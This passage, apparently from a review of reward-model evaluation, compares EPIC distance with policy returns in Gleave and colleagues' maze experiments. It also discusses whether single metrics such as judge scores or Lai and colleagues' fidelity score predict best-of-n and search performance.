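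In their maze experiments, for example, Gleave and colleagues trained policies on four learned rewards, then tested the rewards again in a second maze with the wall in a different place. A return closer to zero is better.

| Learned reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return in the first maze | Return in the second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
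| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Imitation, scoring states | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Imitation, scoring states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance clearly separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes. It did not show which good one was better, since the two were almost equal in the first maze and in the opposite order in the second. The high correlation that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n likewise came from a wide range of reward models.

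A single number may also suit another task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) accepts overall scores for ranking whole language models, where errors on individual prompts can average out. It warns that a judge with good overall scores may still choose badly among answers to the same prompt, and recommends testing those choices directly.

Lai and colleagues' fidelity score is the strongest recent candidate for a single measure, and they call it a more universal predictor than accuracy. But its high correlations all come from reinforcement learning and don't show whether it would also rank the judges correctly for best-of-n or search.
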